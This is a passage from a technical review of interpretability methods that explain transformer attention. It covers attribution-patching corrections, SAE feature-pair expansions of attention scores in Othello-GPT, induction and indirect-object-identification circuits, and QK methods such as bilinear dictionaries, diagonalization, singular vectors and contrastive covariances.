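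They also corrected errors caused by cancellation. An activation's direct effect on the output can nearly cancel its indirect effect through later layers, so a small error in estimating one can make the total estimate far too small. To reduce this problem, they repeated the backward pass once per layer, blocking that layer's gradient each time, and averaged the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Cancellation tends to vary from prompt to prompt, so for averages over many prompts they recommended using only the query-key correction for attention.

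The correction applies when a query or key is itself the activation being patched. If an SAE feature acts through a key several steps later, the feature's gradient still passes through the ordinary softmax. Kramár and colleagues discuss SAE features as a possible application but test only attention components and MLP neurons. Marks and colleagues use integrated gradients, which can reduce the problem for features directly but require more compute.

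### Later corrections

More recent methods try to improve the estimates in other ways. *RelP* (2025) keeps the speed of attribution patching but replaces its gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, so the credit that queries and keys receive depends on the rule chosen for attention. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order term to account for changes in the gradient. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) runs exact patching on a few activations and uses the errors in their estimates to adjust other estimates, within a prompt or across prompts.

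Better estimates of individual effects don't guarantee a better circuit, because a circuit test changes many activations together. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* makes this point. For example, even perfect estimates would count the effect of a query-key match twice, once for each feature. Researchers sometimes abandon the gradient approximations. In preliminary tests for *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models balance parentheses, edge attribution patching did not produce reasonably faithful circuits, so the researchers used real patching on attention heads instead.

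### Total effects and explained edges

A total effect is often enough to decide which features to remove from a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. They found a 67-feature circuit for the Pythia-70M classifier, judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, and removed them without having to work out whether they acted through values or by changing attention. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

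Explaining why a head attended somewhere is harder, and the choice of prompts can hide some of the features responsible. Suppose the patched version of the "Aunt Sally" prompt replaces the first "Aunt" with "Uncle". The feature "previous token was Aunt" changes, so it can receive credit for attracting attention to "Sally". But the final "Aunt" is the same in both prompts, so a feature there that only identifies the current token doesn't change and receives a score of exactly zero. The match depends on both features, but only the first appears in the circuit. Kramár and colleagues mention the related problem that a query can have a negligible effect because the chosen prompts don't change it. Setting features to zero avoids this, but the circuit then also includes features that the model needs for both prompts and that have little to do with the difference under study.

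Gradient estimates also describe only small changes around the recorded activations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, recommends treating large scores as a shortlist to check by patching, because attention patterns and other nonlinear parts of the model may change after an intervention. The set of active features can change too. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) points out that both attribution patching and feature circuits select their features before the intervention. In SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, it finds that most of the change in feature activations comes from features entering or leaving that set.

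## Explaining attention scores with pairs of existing features, 2024

A gradient estimate includes a feature's effect on attention, but it doesn't show which feature at the other token it matched with. In 2024 three of the teams already discussed looked for the matches directly. They took particular attention scores, expanded them into feature pairs, and inspected the largest. For this they used dictionaries that had learned to reconstruct activations or imitate MLP layers. (Wynroe and Sharkey trained dictionaries on the attention pattern itself in the same year, which is a different approach.)

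### One score in Othello-GPT

Heads in Othello-GPT mostly attend either to the current player's own moves or to the opponent's. To study how a head in layer 1 finds the opponent's moves, He et al. split its attention score from token 14 to token 13 into contributions from pairs of components, one on the query side and one on the key side. The largest contributions on the query side came from the position embedding and a feature, both of which mark token 14 as a Black move. On the key side, they came from the position embedding and features that mark token 13 as a White move. The head seems to find the opponent's moves by matching tokens of opposite colours.

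The same evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that the head attends an odd number of tokens back. Players normally alternate, so a move's position in the sequence nearly always indicates its colour. Games in which a player has to pass could distinguish the two explanations.

He et al. say that their method explains single attention scores but not the relative strength of several, which is what the softmax depends on. The number of pairs was also a problem, because they counted about 1,000 active features in each residual stream of this small model, which would make about a million pairs for a single score.

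### Trace, expand and repeat

Ge and colleagues, an overlapping team, combined score expansion with value-path tracing in GPT-2 Small. Their procedure works backwards:

1. Run the model once on a prompt, with transcoders in place of the MLP layers, and record the attention patterns.
2. Choose an output and trace it back through value paths and transcoders, holding the patterns fixed.
3. Find the heads that carry important information in the resulting circuit, and pick out the attention scores behind those moves.
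4. Expand these scores into feature pairs and keep the largest.
5. Treat the features in the leading pairs as new outputs and return to step 2.

The loop must end because a head's queries and keys depend only on earlier layers. GPT-2 Small has twelve layers, so the loop can run for at most twelve rounds. The work can still grow quickly, since every pair adds two features to trace, and each may have arrived through several heads whose attention scores also need explaining.

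Their separate dictionary for each module makes step 5 easier, because every feature in a pair comes from a known layer, where the next trace can start. But it also produces redundant pairs. If two layers each have a "Web" feature and two others each have a "previous token was Web" feature, a single match shows up as four pairs.

Ge and colleagues worry less about the softmax than He and colleagues did. They regard it as a simple final step that doesn't undermine the explanation once the scores are understood. That seems too optimistic when several tokens have similarly high scores.

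### A head that looks for brackets

The simplest case is head 1.1, which carries information from square brackets to a feature that is active inside them. The head attends to both "[" and "]" whatever the current token is. When Ge and colleagues expanded its scores, the main cause was a bias combined with the bracket features at the key token. They print this bias as $b_O$, the usual symbol for an output bias, but an output bias can't affect a score. It is presumably the query bias $b_Q$, which would make the term

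$$f_n\, b_Q^{\top} W_K\, d_n$$

where $n$ is a bracket feature.

The QK circuit therefore does little more than find brackets. The OV circuit distinguishes opening brackets, which switch the in-bracket feature on, from closing brackets, which switch it off. Freezing the attention pattern loses little in a case like this.

The bias term can't explain why attention to the opening bracket declines as the text goes on, because the term is the same for every later token. Competition from other tokens might explain it. If the bracket has a score of 3 and every other token has a score of 0, the bracket's share of attention falls from 0.95 with one other token to 0.50 with twenty. Pairs that involve position features could have a similar effect. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing many scores.

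### The "Web" match in an induction head

The induction case, a sentence that contains "in WebM" twice, needs more rounds. At the second "Web", the model should predict "M". Ge and colleagues went through two value-path traces and two score expansions:

| Question | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the information "M" come from? | Value paths | "M" features at the first "M", mostly through head 5.1 |
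| Why does head 5.1 attend to the first "M"? | Feature pairs | "Web" features at the second "Web" match "previous token was Web" features at the first "M" |
| Where do the "previous token was Web" features come from? | Value paths | Mainly head 2.2, which appears to be a previous-token head |
| Why does head 2.2 attend to the previous token? | Feature pairs | A group of layer 0 attention features that carry position information |

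This is the standard account of induction, with named features at each step, and the circuit is nearly complete. It traces the prediction back to the tokens and their positions through two heads, and it also explains where those heads attend. It mainly leaves unexplained the attention of the layer 0 heads and whatever the dictionaries miss.

The explanation of head 5.1 looks incomplete, though. The "Web" pairs match only one token, and Kissane and colleagues had shown that this head needs a longer match. The head presumably also relies on the repeated "in", but the leading pairs don't include it. If the "Web" pairs make the score for "M" equal to the scores for competing tokens, a modest extra contribution from smaller pairs involving "in" could give "M" most of the attention. Replacing the first "in" with another word and expanding the score again would show which pairs shrink.

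### The "and" signal in indirect object identification

In indirect object identification (IOI), the question is why the name mover heads attend to "Mary" and not "John". Kissane and colleagues concluded that the position signal behind this attention pattern encodes whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and" (see the section on value paths).

Three layer 5 features suggested this idea. Of the hundreds active at the second "John" on at least one prompt, only these three lowered the average logit gap by more than 0.2 when deleted. They also stood out when the team changed only the value inputs to the S-inhibition heads. Two of them respond to a repeated word that first appeared before "and", and the third responds to one that first appeared after it. Layers 3 and 6 have similar features.

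The team's tests with altered sentences are strong evidence against a signal based on absolute position or distance, since 93% of the logit gap remained when both changed. They are also evidence against a signal that only records whether the repeated name came first or second. The word between the names shouldn't affect such a signal, but replacing "and" shrank the gap considerably. Some of the gap remained with every replacement word, so the features may respond weakly to other linking words, or the order of the names may also contribute.

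Ge and colleagues independently found related features, and their trace suggests why induction heads would produce such a signal. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the word after the first "John" is "and". At the second "John", an induction head copies that "and" as usual, even though "and" doesn't come next this time. Later heads can use the copied "and" as a sign that John was the first of the two names. When John is the second name, the word after his name is "went", and the residual stream there carries the information that a phrase like "Mary and John" has just ended. The induction head copies that information instead. The position signal that Wang and colleagues described may thus be ordinary induction used for another purpose.

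### A lookup table for one route

To see how the signal changes attention, Kissane and colleagues examined one route through the circuit. Layer 5 writes features at the second "John", S-inhibition head 8.6 moves them to the final token, and they become part of the query of name mover 9.9. For a layer 5 feature $m$ and a residual-stream feature $n$ at the token that 9.9 might attend to, the contribution to the score is

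$$f_m\, f_n\, \left(W_{OV}^{(8.6)}\, d_m\right)^{\top} W_{QK}^{(9.9)}\, d_n$$

up to the recorded normalisation scales. Calculating this for every active pair gives a lookup table. The formula leaves out how strongly head 8.6 attends to the second "John", so each entry shows what happens if the head moves the feature at full strength. By multiplying through head 8.6's weights, the team also avoided using the layer 8 attention SAE, which had distorted the model's behaviour on IOI.

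They looked at the score for whichever name follows "and". A few features accounted for most of it. On the query side there were four, the three from the deletion experiment and one more. On the key side there were two, both of which seem to respond to names after "and". The effect of the pairs depended on the order of the names:

| Opening of the sentence | Repeated name stood | Name after "and" | Effect on the score for that name |
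|---|---|---|---|
| "When Mary and John went …" | after "and" | John (wrong) | lowers it |
| "When John and Mary went …" | before "and" | Mary (right) | raises it |

The key-side features are the same in both cases, so the difference is in the query. If the repeated name came after "and", the query steers the name mover away from names in that position, which is the inhibition that Wang and colleagues described. If it came before "and", the query steers the name mover towards the other name. Head 8.6 therefore works partly by boosting the right answer, despite its label.

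The difference matters less after the softmax, because raising Mary's score by 2 changes the ratio of attention between the two names exactly as much as lowering John's by 2. But raising Mary's score also reduces attention to the rest of the sentence, while lowering John's increases attention to both Mary and the other tokens.

The eight pairs explained 62% of the variance in the scores over 100 prompts. Entries with at least one error term explained about 15%, and the calculation left out the dictionaries' biases. This is a good result for dictionaries that weren't trained to explain attention, but it covers the score along one route, not head 9.9's whole score. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 24 routes of this kind, because it has induction heads in two layers, four S-inhibition heads and three name movers. The pairs also change sign with the order of the names, so they can explain the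 large difference in scores between the two orders when a set of prompts mixes them. They could explain much less of the variance among prompts with the same order.

The two features that Ge and colleagues found at "Mary" act as keys. There is one for each order of the names, and each has a matching query feature. When Mary comes after "and", the query feature picks out the second of two linked names, which fits these results. When Mary comes first, the other query feature picks out a likely main topic, whereas Kissane and colleagues found suppression of "John" on such sentences. The two findings are compatible because one is about Mary's score and the other is about John's. Ge and colleagues call their interpretation non-rigorous, and it rests on one sentence for each order.

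### How sparse the pairs could be

SAEs aren't perfect, so a messy list of pairs could reflect the dictionary as much as the model. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, avoided this problem by building features for IOI directly from labelled prompts. They described each prompt by three attributes: the indirect object, the repeated name, and which of them comes first. The feature for a value such as "the repeated name is John" is the average activation over all prompts with that value, minus the average over all prompts. They used 20,000 prompts to calculate these features for the queries, keys, values and outputs of all 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

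Three features plus the overall average approximate each query or key well, so an attention score has only nine feature pairs, plus terms involving the averages. Many of these interactions were close to zero, and the few that weren't were the ones the known circuit predicts. Some of this agreement comes from the set-up, since the team took the attributes from Wang and colleagues' account. But that choice of attributes didn't force the other pairs to be small, so the result supports the idea that a few matches determine these scores.

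Makelov and colleagues also found that ordinary SAEs can miss information the model uses. The queries of name mover 10.0 contain both the indirect object and the repeated name, and removing either one changed the logit gap by about 0.5. They trained many SAEs on these queries with different settings. The SAEs reliably learned features for individual indirect objects but very few for individual repeated names. The main difference between the two seems to be that the indirect object's part of the query is slightly larger. When the researchers shrank that part, the SAEs learned more features for repeated names.

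Any method that reuses existing dictionaries can miss a small part of the query that has a large effect on attention, because SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction and may not give that part its own feature. Expanding the score into pairs of features then puts the part's contribution into the error terms or hides it inside another feature.

### Feature tables from weights alone

All of these studies needed prompts, but one can also calculate pair weights for a whole dictionary without running the model. These weights show which features a head could match, rather than why it attended to a particular position. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* did this in 2026 for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and for Llama-3.1-8B. For each head, it calculates the score between every residual-stream feature at the previous layer as a query and every such feature as a key.

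The paper then applies a softmax to each row, as if every feature in the dictionary were a separate token to attend to. A feature counts as a "query specialist" if, in at least one head, the ten keys it attends to most receive more than 95% of its simulated attention. It counts as a "key hub" if the ten queries that attend to it most each give it more than 25% of their attention on average. Both kinds appear at every depth.

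In the Gemma models, the number of specialists rises and falls every two layers. This matches the design of Gemma 2, which alternates between layers that attend only to nearby text and layers that attend to all of it. Llama-3.1 has no such oscillation. The tables therefore seem to reflect a real difference between the layers, even though they were computed without any text.

The simulated attention still differs greatly from attention on real text. Each feature is normalised alone, as if it made up its token's entire residual stream. If each feature in a pair makes up only a fifth of its token's stream, the pair contributes one twenty-fifth of the value in the table. The table also includes pairs that never occur together, the problem Wynroe and Sharkey raised.

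To check the tables against the model, the researchers removed specialists on prompts that activated them strongly, and compared the effect with that of removing a non-specialist of similar size active at the same token. Removing a query specialist changed the predicted head's attention more in 93% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model and layer, and the typical change was at least 43 times as large. For key hubs, the figures were 88% to 98% and at least 9 times. The tables are good at finding features that affect a given head. But the researchers removed only one feature at a time, so the test doesn't show that a query specialist draws attention to the particular key features its row predicts.

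Weights and prompts can also complement each other. Bushnaq and colleagues measure both how strongly a pair of pieces from their query and key matrices can interact, according to the weights, and how strongly the pair does interact on a given text.

### Choosing the scores and testing the pairs

The teams that expanded attention scores on prompts had to choose which scores to examine. He et al. chose a head whose behaviour was already familiar, and Kissane et al. took both heads from Wang et al.'s circuit. Ge et al. found heads through their own traces, which is a more general method. However, a value-path trace highlights tokens that a head attended to, so the analyst tends to expand those tokens' scores, and the cause may be in the score of a token that the head ignored.

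Suppose "Mary" and "John" would both have a score of 3, and inhibition lowers the score for "John" to −1. The share of attention on "Mary" rises from 0.5 to 0.98, although none of the pairs in its score has changed. "John" now receives so little attention that its value path is negligible, and a trace would probably drop it. This happens in sentences like "When Mary and John went …", where Kissane and colleagues found the inhibition by looking directly at the score for "John". It would be safer to expand the difference between the attended token's score and the scores of its main rivals.

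The evidence for individual pairs is also mostly indirect. A pair's share of a score is calculated from the terms that make up the score, and the 62% in IOI is a share of variance. Neither involves changing the pair and measuring the effect on the model. Kissane and colleagues did delete the main query-side features, but deleting a feature removes it from every pair it belongs to and from every value path. A more precise test would subtract a single pair's contribution from the score, recompute the softmax and run the rest of the model, without removing either feature from its other pairs or from the value paths.

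It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond the chosen examples. Ge and colleagues say that their circuits are specific to particular inputs and might not generalise, which they see as a trade-off for so much detail. However, *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) applied their procedure to a two-layer model with sparse replacements for both its attention and MLP layers. Alternating between tracing features and ablating query-key interactions produced a clear graph of induction, though the model was too limited to show more interesting behaviour.

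## Learning features from the attention pattern itself, 2024 to 2026

A dictionary trained to reconstruct activations can miss the part of a query that matters for attention, as Makelov and colleagues found with the repeated name in indirect object identification (IOI). It also uses up features on score differences that the softmax erases. In July 2024, Wynroe and Sharkey tried training features directly on the attention pattern in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*. Other researchers have since looked for the matching parts of queries and keys in different ways, some without a dictionary.

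### Training on the pattern

Suppose a token's scores for three earlier tokens are 7, −10 and −20, and a dictionary reproduces them as 7, −14 and −14. The squared error is 52, but the first token still gets practically all the attention. Suppose instead that two earlier tokens each have a score of 1, and the dictionary gives 2 and 0. The squared error is only 2, but the first token's share of attention rises from 0.5 to 0.88. Training on squared error would therefore prioritize correcting the first error, even though the second changes the attention pattern far more.

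Wynroe and Sharkey used the KL divergence between the true and rebuilt attention patterns instead. This is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero only when they are identical. They trained two networks side by side, one for queries and one for keys, on each of layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 Small. Each network reads the residual stream after layer normalisation, passes it through 2,400 sparse features, and outputs the queries or keys for all 12 heads at once. Apart from the weight given to each term, the training loss is

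$$\mathcal{L} = D(\hat q, \hat k) + D(q, \hat k) + D(\hat q, k) + \lambda \sum_n |f_n|^{1/2}$$

where $q$ and $k$ are the model's own queries and keys, $\hat q$ and $\hat k$ are the rebuilt ones, and $D$ is the divergence between the true pattern and the pattern that the two vectors in brackets produce. The last term keeps the number of active features low.

The second and third terms are meant partly to stabilize training. They also keep the rebuilt vectors close to the original ones, because with the first term alone, the networks could rotate every query and key in the same way without changing any dot products.

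The trained networks had an L0 of 14 to 20 on each side. Even together, they had fewer features, and fewer active at once, than the best residual-stream SAEs for the same layers. Wynroe and Sharkey also briefly tried reconstructing queries and keys directly, which took about 16,000 features to produce comparably good attention patterns. They didn't optimise that comparison, but it supports their claim that much of the variation in queries and keys is irrelevant to attention.

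The model's loss stayed close to the original when the rebuilt patterns were put into it as it ran. This is a fairly weak test, because deleting a layer's attention pattern didn't do much harm either. The rebuilt patterns had some minor errors where attention was spread over many tokens.

### The learned mask

The first stage produces query features and key features but doesn't show which ones matter to each other. In the second stage, Wynroe and Sharkey rebuilt each head's score from feature pairs and gave every pair an adjustable multiplier $\mu$:

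$$\hat s^{(h)}_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n f_m(x_i)\, f_n(x_j)\, w^{(h)}_{mn}\, \mu^{(h)}_{mn}$$

Here $w^{(h)}_{mn}$ is the dot product of feature $m$'s query and feature $n$'s key in head $h$. The full formula also has a bias term. All the multipliers start at 1. Training keeps the attention pattern close to the true one while a sparsity penalty pushes the multipliers towards zero, so a pair keeps a nonzero multiplier only if removing it would change where the head attends.

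Of the roughly 69 million multipliers in a layer (2,400 × 2,400 × 12), between 25,000 and 51,000 remained. As Wynroe and Sharkey point out, the reduction of more than 99.9% is inflated because 80% to 95% of the features died during training, and deleting their pairs has no effect.

| Layer | Live query features | Live key features | Multipliers for live pairs, all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 | about 905,000 |
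| 6 | 157 | 256 | about 482,000 |
| 10 | 270 | 466 | about 1.5 million |

Even without the mask, discarding the dead features would remove 98% or 99% of the multipliers. Wynroe and Sharkey estimate that the mask removed 80% to 90% of the multipliers among live features. The counts in the table imply slightly more, at least 89%.

The small number of live features could mean that attention in these layers depends on only a few hundred directions. The number hardly changed when Wynroe and Sharkey varied the dictionary size and learning rate, which supports this reading. But they hadn't used the standard techniques for reviving dead features and suspected their training was far from optimal.

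The surviving features were unusually dense. If 14 to 20 query features are active at a time and only 144 to 270 are alive, the average one is active on between 5% and 14% of tokens. In Ge and colleagues' attention SAEs, the average was about 0.3%. A feature that is active on one token in ten is hard to interpret precisely.

Explaining a single score may still take many terms. With 14 to 20 features active on each side, two tokens have 196 to 400 feature pairs. If the mask removes 80% to 90% of those, about 20 to 80 remain for each head. A head in GPT-2 Small already computes its score as a sum of only 64 products, one for each dimension of its queries and keys, so any advantage of using feature pairs has to come mostly from their being easier to understand.

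### Names and the start of the text

Wynroe and Sharkey tested the method on two heads from the IOI circuit to avoid picking easy examples. Head 10.0 is a name mover, and head 10.7 makes the correct name less likely. The same feature pair was the most active in both. Its key feature responds to names, and its query feature seems to respond to prepositions and conjunctions, such as the final "to". The two heads apparently find names in the same way, but their OV circuits do opposite things with them.

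Another query feature, which responds to titles that should precede a name, also matched the name feature. The two query features affected head 10.0 to different degrees. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest that this could help explain why the model has several seemingly redundant name movers, since each might specialise in different contexts.

These pairs explain why the heads attend to names, but not why head 10.0 attends more to "Mary" than to "John", since a key feature that responds equally to both names contributes equally to both attention scores. Explaining the difference would require pairs with features that distinguish the two names, such as the "and" features that Kissane and colleagues found.

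One of the densest query features was hard to interpret on its own, but the mask helped explain it. In several heads, the mask paired it with a key feature that is active only on the start-of-text marker. Heads often attend to this marker when they have no useful information to move. Biases alone would produce the same pull towards the marker at every token, but a query feature lets the model switch heads off only at some tokens. Such a feature would need to be dense because heads are often idle.

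Other pairs were plausible, such as a query feature for months paired with a key feature for numbers that might complete the date. But many were "extremely opaque", and the interpretations are based on the examples that activated each feature most strongly.

### QK diagonalization

The mask starts from every possible pair, which gets expensive as the dictionaries grow. Jermyn and colleagues tried to avoid this in 2025 with QK diagonalization, in which each query feature can match only one key feature. The score becomes a single sum:

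$$\hat s_{ij} = \sum_n g_n(q_i)\, h_n(k_j)$$

For "Aunt Sally", one feature could have "the current token is Aunt" as its query side $g_n$ and "the previous token was Aunt" as its key side $h_n$. With 2,400 features, there are 2,400 pairs per head instead of 5.76 million. But the dictionary has to learn a key property several times when that property matches several query properties to different degrees, as the name feature did in head 10.0.

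Jermyn and colleagues trained these features to minimise the squared error between the true and reconstructed attention patterns, with sparsity penalties on each side and on the product of the two. They wanted a normalised error of about 0.25 or less with far fewer active features than the head has dimensions, because a description that needed as many features as dimensions would be no sparser than the head's own calculation. They struggled to find a set-up that achieved both.

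In almost every version, on the order of 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the net effect on attention scores. With training on one head at a time, the other features were mostly dead. With training on all the heads in a layer together, half of the other features raised scores and half lowered them, so their effects cancelled out. Adding more features didn't reduce the error.

The induction features were often easy to interpret and more sophisticated than simple token matching. Some handled induction on surnames, words for directions, or syllables in words that start with C or K.

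The team suspected that the problem was restricting each side of a feature to one number, not poor training. Under that restriction, a head that looks for any repeated word needs a separate feature for every word it can match. So they started working on high-rank features, in which $g_n$ and $h_n$ are vectors and their dot product replaces the ordinary product. A single high-rank feature could in principle represent "these two words are the same".

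Wynroe and Sharkey's more accurate patterns don't necessarily contradict this result. Their method allowed hundreds of pairs for each score, while diagonalization at the same L0 allows at most 14 to 20. The two teams also used different training losses.

### Singular vectors of the QK matrix

Linear algebra provides a diagonal form without any training. The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a head's QK matrix into

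$$W_{QK} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}, \qquad s_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, (x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

where the query directions $u_k$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the key directions $v_k$. Each query direction interacts with just one key direction, and the strength of the interaction is the singular value $\sigma_k$. There are 64 terms because heads in GPT-2 Small have 64 dimensions.

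Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that a few of these terms usually account for a high attention score. They treat the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less as noise and the rest as signal. For example, if the contributions are 6, 3, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −2, the last four are noise because they add up to −1, and the signal is 6 and 3.

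Across 256 IOI prompts, the signal usually consisted of 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often two or three. The terms also fit what the heads do. The previous-token head 4.11 mainly used one term, and the S-inhibition head 8.6 regularly used about six. The duplicate-token head 3.0 used a wide range, as one might expect since it has to compare whole tokens. The important terms weren't simply those with the largest singular values, so a few dominant directions in the matrix don't fully explain the result.

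Low counts alone are weak evidence, though, because the rule would also leave only a few terms as signal if the 64 contributions were random and happened to have a small positive sum. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) ran a better test, which measured sparsity without the noise rule. They subtracted the average score of the competing tokens so that the decomposition concerned what made one token stand out. In Pythia-160M, the decomposition became sparser over training, but this trend disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors and kept the singular values the same. For heads in the IOI circuit, one to four terms were typically enough to account for the relative score, although some heads were much less sparse.

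They also studied why singular vectors should line up with features at all. In a small artificial model, they trained a head to attend whenever feature $x_1$ was in the query token and $y_1$ was in the key token. They proved that under these conditions the trained QK matrix has only one nonzero singular value, and that its query direction is

$$u_1 \propto \Sigma_X^{-1} x_1$$

where $\Sigma_X$ describes how evenly the features spread over the available directions. If they are perfectly even, $u_1$ points exactly along $x_1$. If not, it tilts away. With features about as uneven as the most extreme layers of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity in the artificial model was still above 0.75 (1 would be perfect alignment).

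Singular vectors must be perpendicular to each other, but features need not be. In the artificial model, this mismatch caused little trouble while the head had enough dimensions, because the features it used moved until they were nearly perpendicular to the rest. When the head had too many features to handle, some of them had to share singular vectors.

The SVD can also fail to separate matches when a head responds to them equally strongly. If the head matches "Aunt" with "Aunt" and "Uncle" with "Uncle" at the same strength, the two singular values are equal, and the SVD can return mixtures of "Aunt" and "Uncle" that fit the matrix just as well as the separate words. A duplicate-token head may be close to this case.

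### Tracing signals between heads

Singular vectors can also show which earlier heads caused a later head to attend to a particular token. Franco and Crovella project each earlier head's output onto the directions in the later head's signal, at both the query token and the key token. They keep the smallest group of earlier heads whose projections account for at least 70% of the total, then repeat the process from those heads.

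Most earlier heads seemed to contribute to the name movers without this filtering, but with it head 8.6 stood out for both of the name movers examined. Of the heads in the trace's most frequent connections, 52% belonged to Wang and colleagues' circuit, and the trace included 69% of that circuit's heads. It also showed that information marking "Mary" as a target for the name movers enters the residual stream very early.

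To test individual connections, they removed the signal from an earlier head's output or doubled it. Removing it nearly always reduced the gap between the two names' logits, and doubling it generally increased the gap. As a control, they removed randomly chosen directions of the same head. The changes were tiny, with a cosine similarity between the altered and original vectors generally above 0.999 when they changed only the later head's input. The traces left out MLP layers and all attention to the first token, so the traces couldn't show what Wynroe and Sharkey's "start of text" feature does.

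ACC++, the later method from Franco and colleagues that recomputes the softmax as it removes signals, also uses singular vectors, but its unit is narrower, consisting of one earlier component writing in one singular direction. A language model proposed descriptions for more than 50,000 such signals from IOI prompts. A signal counted as interpretable if its description fitted text that strongly activated it better than random text. By this lenient standard, which only required a description to do better than chance, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

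The IOI results partly agree with those from dictionary methods. When the indirect object comes second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal for the second item in a pair. Head 8.6 writes the matching signal at "to", and name mover 9.9 attends to "Kelly". Ge and colleagues had found a very similar match with SAE features. When the indirect object comes first, ACC++ finds vaguer cues about sentence structure, while Ge and colleagues found a feature for a likely main topic. The match therefore seems unlikely to be a product of one method when the indirect object comes second, but this is less certain when it comes first.

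### Contrastive covariances

A researcher who already suspects what a head is matching can look for that match directly. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, collect many queries and keys in which some property matches and many in which it doesn't, with everything else held as constant as possible. They then calculate

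$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q k^{\top} \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q k^{\top} \mid \text{no match}\big]$$

Anything unrelated to the property should cancel out. The SVD of $\Delta C$ gives the directions in the queries and keys that encode the match, and the number of large singular values gives the dimension of the subspace they span. The calculation needs labelled examples but no trained features.

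Lee and colleagues applied this to prompts that state which box each of several objects is in and then ask about one of them, such as the jam. Earlier work had suggested that models can find the right box either by its place in the list or by the object's identity. To isolate place, the researchers used the same nine objects in every prompt, shuffled their order, and always asked about the same one. To isolate identity, they copied each prompt and replaced the object in both the list and the question, so that "the jam is in box Z" became "the pen is in box Z", while the correct box and its place stayed the same. The box in the original prompt served as the match and the box in the copy as the non-match.

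In Llama 3.1-8B, the match by place usually had two or three dimensions, and the match by identity usually had nine or ten. In a different task, finding list items that belong to a category such as fruit, each category needed only one dimension.

They tested the directions by swapping the relevant part of the key at the correct box with the same part of the key at another box. Swapping either the place or the identity part moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping along random directions had a negligible effect. The place directions also worked for objects that weren't in the prompts used to find the directions. In the category task, the swap moved some but not all of the attention, so those heads must use other information too.

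Lee and colleagues use the same directions to split each query into a place part, an identity part and a remainder, each of which contributes its own share of the attention score. The remainder shows how much they haven't explained. If the place and identity directions overlap, whichever part they remove first includes the overlap.

In a small trained head with known features, the method recovered the correct dimensions as long as the head had enough dimensions for all the features. When it didn't, the features shared dimensions and the results became unreliable. Even with enough dimensions, the head sometimes split what the researchers had defined as one feature into several independent ones. The method can confirm that a head uses a proposed distinction, but it can't find distinctions that nobody thought to test, or show that the model treats the proposed distinction as a single unit.

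### Different units and different tests

Bushnaq, Sharkey and colleagues used pieces of the query and key weight matrices as their units. They trained the pieces to preserve the model's output, rather than its attention patterns, even when an adversary chose which supposedly unnecessary pieces to remove. Each piece can span several heads, so a single pair of query and key pieces can describe attention superposition.

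| Method | Unit | Where the units come from | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wynroe and Sharkey | Any query feature with any key feature | Training on the pattern | Rebuild the pattern from the surviving pairs |
| Jermyn and colleagues | A query feature with its fixed key partner | Training on the pattern | Rebuild the pattern, then remove features |
| Franco and Crovella | A pair of singular vectors in one head | The head's weights | Remove or double a signal and measure the logit gap |
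| Lee and colleagues | A group of query directions with a group of key directions | Labelled examples | Swap part of two keys and measure attention |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | A query piece with a key piece, across heads | Training on the model's output | Remove a piece or a pair and measure attention |

Rebuilding an attention pattern tests all the units together. It can show that the set is sufficient, but a pair could be necessary and still have a misleading label. Franco and Crovella's test measures the effect on the model's answer, but it changes only one side of a match at a time and may affect other matches that use the same directions. Lee and colleagues' swap is more specific about where attention goes, but they measured its effect on attention, not on the final answer.

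Bushnaq and colleagues came closest to testing a single pair when they studied the query piece and key piece that are nearly always active and together draw attention to recent tokens. Removing the query piece greatly reduced this attention in every head that had a lot of it, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference. They also subtracted only this pair's contribution from the scores, leaving each piece's contributions to other pairs intact. On the prompts they examined, this also eliminated the strong attention to recent tokens.

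The methods also differ on whether a match should be a single pair of directions. One pair seems to be enough for a category like fruit or for the previous-token head 4.11. Matching a word's identity seems to take more: nine or ten dimensions in Lee and colleagues' experiments, a wide range of singular vectors in head 3.0, and perhaps the high-rank features that Jermyn and colleagues turned to. Induction depends on matching words, so a method limited to single directions can describe it only as a long list of separate matches for "Aunt", "Web" and every other word.

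Most of these methods explain a head's attention without tracing the matching features back to their causes. Wynroe and Sharkey left this tracing and the OV circuit to future work. Their features read from the residual stream, so a value-path trace could in principle continue from them. ACC++ traces signals back through earlier heads, but when a signal comes from an MLP layer, the trace doesn't show what caused that layer to produce it.

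## Frozen attention patterns in attribution graphs, March 2025

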